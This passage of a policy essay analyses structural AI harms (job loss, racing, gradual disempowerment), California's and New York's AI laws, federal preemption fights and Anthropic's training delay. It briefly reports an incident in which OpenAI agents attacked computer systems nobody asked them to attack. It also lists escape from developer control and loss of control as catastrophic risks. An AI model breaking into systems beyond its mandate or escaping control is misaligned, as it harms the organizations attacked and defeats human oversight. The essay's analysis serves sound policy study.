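The third prediction has become too easy to satisfy, because people now sue so often that almost any redesign will follow a related lawsuit within a year, whatever prompted it. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats came a year after Garcia sued, and OpenAI's parental controls came a month after the Raines sued, so both fit the prediction. OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering update in April 2025 is close to an exception, because users' complaints were enough to prompt it.

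New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, may provide the first good test of the fifth prediction, because most of the features it bans are things a chatbot writes. California's time limits apply regardless of what the chatbot writes, so a court that accepted Judge Conway's distinction would probably find them easier to uphold.

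## AI harms that no single product causes

The families suing OpenAI can show a court one chatbot and the messages it produced. An accountant whose employer replaces her with software has no comparable evidence, because the software worked properly and did her job cheaply.

### Accident, misuse and structure

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) is the best-known account of AI harms that no single product causes. At the time, most people sorted AI risks into accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, in which a person uses it unethically. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories cover only the last step before the harm. A technology can also change people's incentives, so that competent and well-meaning people make dangerous choices. They called this a structural risk. Their example was the European railways of 1914. The trains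 ran as intended, but their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, which some historians think helped turn a crisis into a world war.

Misuse roughly corresponds to the user framing, and accident to the product framing. Zwetsloot and Dafoe identify a structural risk by asking whether the danger would stay about the same if one person or company behaved differently. They suggest that asking why a slope was so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the avalanche. The claim that the danger would stay about the same is close to the substitution premise in structural explanations of public health, and it can be false in the same way.

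One harm can also fit two categories. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that a jumpy car would look bad beside competitors' cars, and were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. A lawyer can name the disabled brake as a defect, but the pressure explains why the engineers disabled it and why another company's engineers might do something similar.

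The labels also affect blame. In a discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah said that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that nobody in particular was at fault. A careless company would therefore prefer the structural label.

### Job loss, racing and gradual disempowerment

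To check a structural claim about AI, it helps to ask whether fixing a specific defect in one model would prevent the harm.

Withdrawing or fixing a single AI product usually wouldn't prevent job loss. If three companies sell models that could each replace the same 100 workers at a firm, withdrawing one of them saves no jobs. Fixing a model's faults might even eliminate more jobs, since employers would trust it with more work. Dario Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that lasting job losses may be an intrinsic property of a technology that broadly replicates human thinking. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, so his argument applies to his own company's products.

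Pressure to release models early affects the whole industry, but the resulting harms can involve a specific product. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings from inside the company months before its models started breaking into other organizations' systems. If that report is right, a court could judge a particular decision about a particular product. Amodei adds that similar but less severe incidents happened at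 other companies, including his own, as one would expect if the incidents share a cause.

The purest structural case is gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing it. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
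2. AI could fill more and more of these roles at lower cost.
3. Organizations that refuse to use it will tend to lose to those that do.
4. As institutions come to need people less, they will have less reason to serve them, and people will have less power to object.

No step requires a malfunction, a hostile system or a sudden advance in AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise describes a process with no single agent or defining event. It concludes that much of managing this process would have to happen after release, by controlling how society adopts AI and making sure people can still meet their needs.

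The weakest step in the argument is probably the one from replacing workers to ignoring citizens. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that voting rights survive only while somebody has the power to defend them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this account and a similar one, points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress while people gradually lose influence. Strikes, elections or regulation could interrupt both. The hypothesis would be easier to test if its supporters named measurements, such as labour's share of income or governments' reliance on wage taxes, and the levels they expect by a given year.

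| Harm | Can anyone name a defect in one model? | Would withdrawing one model help? |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Rarely, since the model works | Hardly, if rivals sell an equally good one |
| Racing to release | Often, after an incident | It would stop that incident, but not the pressure |
| Gradual loss of influence | No | No |

### Safety in the model or in society

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, accept that AI has structural effects but doubt that anyone can deal with its dangers mainly by changing models. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that inventions can come quickly but organizations take years or decades to adopt them, which gives societies time to adjust.

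Their main argument about safety is that a model lacks the context to detect misuse. A model asked to write a marketing email cannot detect whether the sender will use it to steal passwords, but an email provider can see that the same message went to a million strangers, and a bank can stop a suspicious transfer. They would therefore put most defences downstream, in email filters, software updates, laboratories and hospitals. They also oppose restricting powerful models to a few licensed companies, because that would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if a restricted capability leaked.

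Supporters of the product framing reply that a few companies build the most capable models, so regulators can address the danger at its source. Republican congressman Scott Franklin used this reasoning to support a federal bill that he said focuses on a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares these models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before anyone may fly them.

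Keeping dangerous instructions out of a model makes more sense when little can stop the harm after the model answers. This is the case for a new pathogen, whereas a phishing email passes through several systems that could block it. Neither removing instructions from the model nor blocking harms later does much about job loss.

Both sides also have a problem with timing. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption, but their view looks weakest in software. Amodei reports that in four years models went from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, though those companies are probably the fastest adopters anywhere. But if Chinese developers are 6 to 12 months behind American ones, as Amodei estimates, a rule for American companies alone would delay a dangerous capability by about that long, and society would still need downstream defences afterwards.

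### What California and New York require

California first tried the product approach with SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024. The bill would have barred companies from releasing a powerful model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that its rules applied whether or not a system was used in a high-risk setting. In September 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53.

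SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it imposes its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company like Anthropic, whose leaked prospectus, Basu reports, laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

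New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. The amended law dropped the ban and largely copied California's SB 53. It requires incident reports within 72 hours, creates an office to oversee developers, and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

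In both states a weaker measure replaced a stronger one. Newsom's veto was close to deflection because he shifted attention from the model to its users' circumstances. Uncertainty about the risks was a better reason for caution. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly how the risks would appear or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have missed the most important ones. His company supported both final laws and another in Illinois.

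SB 53 is about dangerous products, though it is known as a response to the largest risks of AI. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The causes it lists include help with weapons, cyberattacks and escape from the developer's control. If AI eliminated a million jobs over five years, or slowly made elected governments irrelevant, the law would not require any company to report it.

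### Proposals that have not become law

Several stronger measures had detailed proposals by December 2026, but in the United States none of them bound a developer.

| Measure | What it would do | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing or approval | Let a government block unsafe models | In a Senate draft and Amodei's proposals |
| Strict liability | Make developers pay for harm even if they were careful | Proposed, with Amodei favouring liability based on fault |
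| Limits on pace | Slow the training of new models or their use in AI research | Voluntary steps by Anthropic |
| Worker support | Insure wages, reward employers who keep staff, pay long-term income support | Proposed |
| International rules | Bind rival countries to similar limits | No treaty on the pace of AI, but a US–China incident hotline |

The European Union has gone further than the United States. Its AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents.

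Amodei's testing proposal covers four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the others. An outside body would test each large model, and the government could block any that posed an unacceptable risk. The proposal limits that power to the four dangers partly to stop officials from using it against companies they dislike.

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that companies should pay when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they obeyed a safety law. Strict liability would go further and make them pay even when they took reasonable care, but it could still give them too little reason to reduce the risk of very large harms. Suppose a careful company has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, an expected cost of $100 million. If the company is worth $100 billion,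 it can't pay more than that, so its own expected cost is at most $10 million. Mowshowitz thinks liability is vital but not enough on its own.

Supporting workers requires no finding of fault and no proof that a particular model caused a particular layoff, so it avoids the main difficulty with lawsuits, but a legislature must be willing to raise the money. Amodei's suggestions include wage insurance, which compensates people who have to take a lower-paying job. If a scheme paid half the difference, someone who moved from a $60,000 job to a $40,000 one would receive $10,000 a year, and a million such workers would cost $10 billion. He also proposes tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs and, if the demand for labour falls permanently, a basic income funded by taxes on relevant companies or on capital gains.

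### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training. The delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend) and the security of its weights, the numbers anyone would need to copy it. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), no incident had prompted the delay. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company also moved more than 100 staff to safety work.

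Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Such a delay would erase half of a three-month lead. That is a real commercial sacrifice, which counts against the claim that competition leaves companies no choice.

Anthropic's six-week delay probably had little effect on the field as a whole. Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, about 5–7% of the delay's length. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, notes that Anthropic's other research continued, and suspects that the model slightly underestimates the effect. But the estimate measures only postponement. The delay would have been worth far more if Anthropic used the six weeks to prevent a theft of its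 weights.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use a new frontier model for research into more capable models during the new model's first 14 days. Lifland expects this to matter more if the company continues the practice, delaying full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If that wait applied to every improvement from January 2027, Lifland estimates the delays would grow to about two months for AI research and 3.5 to 5 months for white-collar work.

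Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks a 14-day wait for each generation of models is almost absurdly short. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. The waits would then total 84 days, but the real delay would be shorter because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait.

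Amodei hopes that one company's example will change the others, which he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had attracted them to Anthropic. Almost without fail, he writes, the other companies then took more interest in that practice. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front for this to work well, so the company also encourages its rivals to race towards more powerful AI.

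AI companies that want to slow down together may break the law if they coordinate in certain ways without government support. This legal obstacle is the strongest evidence that the cause is structural. Anthropic can give up part of its own lead, but only a government can safely let all the companies slow down at once. Anthropic has also asked for a rule that would bind it as well as its competitors.

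### The fight over preemption

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation with no federal rules in its place, and the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that December. Later proposals offered something in return:

- In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also stop states from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the 269-page draft included audits twice a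 year, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours.
- In July they and other members introduced the FRONTIER Act, with national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments.
- In September Senate negotiators had a draft that combined a duty of care with a power to block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It too would override state AI laws.

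Supporters of preemption say that a patchwork of state rules would burden developers and slow innovation. Levy reports that governors themselves acknowledge that the federal government can do more about AI's threats, which also supports preemption. Opponents answer that states have been the ones acting. Amodei wants any federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed. Mowshowitz agrees about frontier models but sees room for uniform federal rules on deepfakes, content labels and child safety. Under that approach, Congress could override California's and New York's chatbot laws but leave SB 53 in place.

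Whether a call for national action is a delaying tactic depends mainly on what it offers. The 2025 ban offered no protection, so it could only have produced delay. The 2026 drafts went beyond SB 53 in some respects, so a safety advocate could reasonably have accepted the exchange. But states that wait for a better law may not get one. Suppose state rules would cut a risk by 20% and a federal law would cut it by 60%. If the federal bill has a one-in-four chance of passing, states that wait can expect a cut of 15%. Waiting makes sense only if the chance exceeds one in three. If the federal law sets a floor, states can act first and don't have to choose between acting and waiting.

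The mismatch of scale is also smaller for frontier safety than the patchwork argument suggests. Many of the leading developers have their headquarters in California and can hardly avoid doing business there, so the state can regulate them for the whole country. Neither California nor Congress can regulate a Chinese developer. Lifland argues that making the risks very small would take a slowdown of many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore require an international agreement. Yet *How to pace the US frontier*, from his own organization, the AI Futures Project, suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good. The need for a treaty is no reason to postpone a state law that requires incident reports, which negotiators could later use as evidence.

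Job loss from AI is harder for a single state to address than for the nation. A state that taxed AI companies heavily enough to support displaced workers could drive some of them away, and a deep fall in employment would shrink its tax revenue just as more people needed help.

Congress had passed none of these bills by the end of November. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, writes that federal legislation had largely stalled but that this could change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. Washington instead produced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. It calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".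 The accord appeared about two weeks after reports of the Senate draft, but nobody has shown that the draft lost any votes because of it. The accord also left responsibility with the companies, so it isn't deflection in the usual sense.

### Where gambling, opioids and social media are poor guides

Lawsuits and inquiries in the three histories began with people who had already been hurt. A gambler's widow or a dead teenager's parents could testify. Most of the people an engineered pandemic would kill don't know they are at risk, so they can't sue or organize. Near misses have to take the place of victims, so incident reports are more valuable than they would be for gambling machines.

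Irreversible harm also leaves less room to learn by trial and error. Purdue's crush-resistant pill came 14 years late, but methadone and naloxone could still save many of the people who had become dependent. A society that had lost control of its AI systems might have no comparable remedy. This strengthens the case for acting on uncertain evidence. But the same argument applies to feared disasters that never happen, so somebody still has to estimate how likely the disaster is.

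The oddest difference is how the makers behave. Purdue's staff told doctors that OxyContin was less addictive than other painkillers, and gambling companies say most customers play safely. Anthropic, according to Basu, warned prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Leaked documents do less damage to a company that has already published the worst possibility itself, and a failure-to-warn claim against it is harder to win. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of hype and of seeking rules that suit it. A warning can be true even if it serves the company's interests, but it does not excuse carelessness. The reported warnings inside OpenAI more closely resemble the older histories.

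Finally, governments want more from AI than they wanted from gambling machines. Britain could replace lost machine revenue by raising another tax, but a government could not make up for losing a military or scientific lead over China that way. Basu writes that Trump vowed not to "stifle" the technology and increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president promoted working with AI companies over regulating them.

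### The structural predictions so far

Two of the seven predictions about AI safeguards concern structure, and both have held so far.

The fourth prediction was that governments that rely on AI companies for growth or tax revenue would weaken proposed rules unless something offset the expected loss. California and New York both dropped the proposed ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, and the federal government chose a voluntary pact. These cases fit the prediction but do not show that financial reliance was the cause. Newsom also cited flaws in the bill, and Washington's rivalry with China might have led to the same result even if AI companies paid no tax. The new Congress will be a better test because a different party will be in control in January, while the country's financial interest in AI will be much the same.

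The sixth was that injuries traceable to one product would lead to more binding safeguards than harms with many sources. Chatbot suits and laws have produced time limits, audits and bans on particular features, while the main proposals for displaced workers have not been adopted. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are a partial exception, since legislators passed them before anyone could name a victim. But both laws concern disasters that investigators could trace to a particular model, and neither covers job losses like the accountant's.
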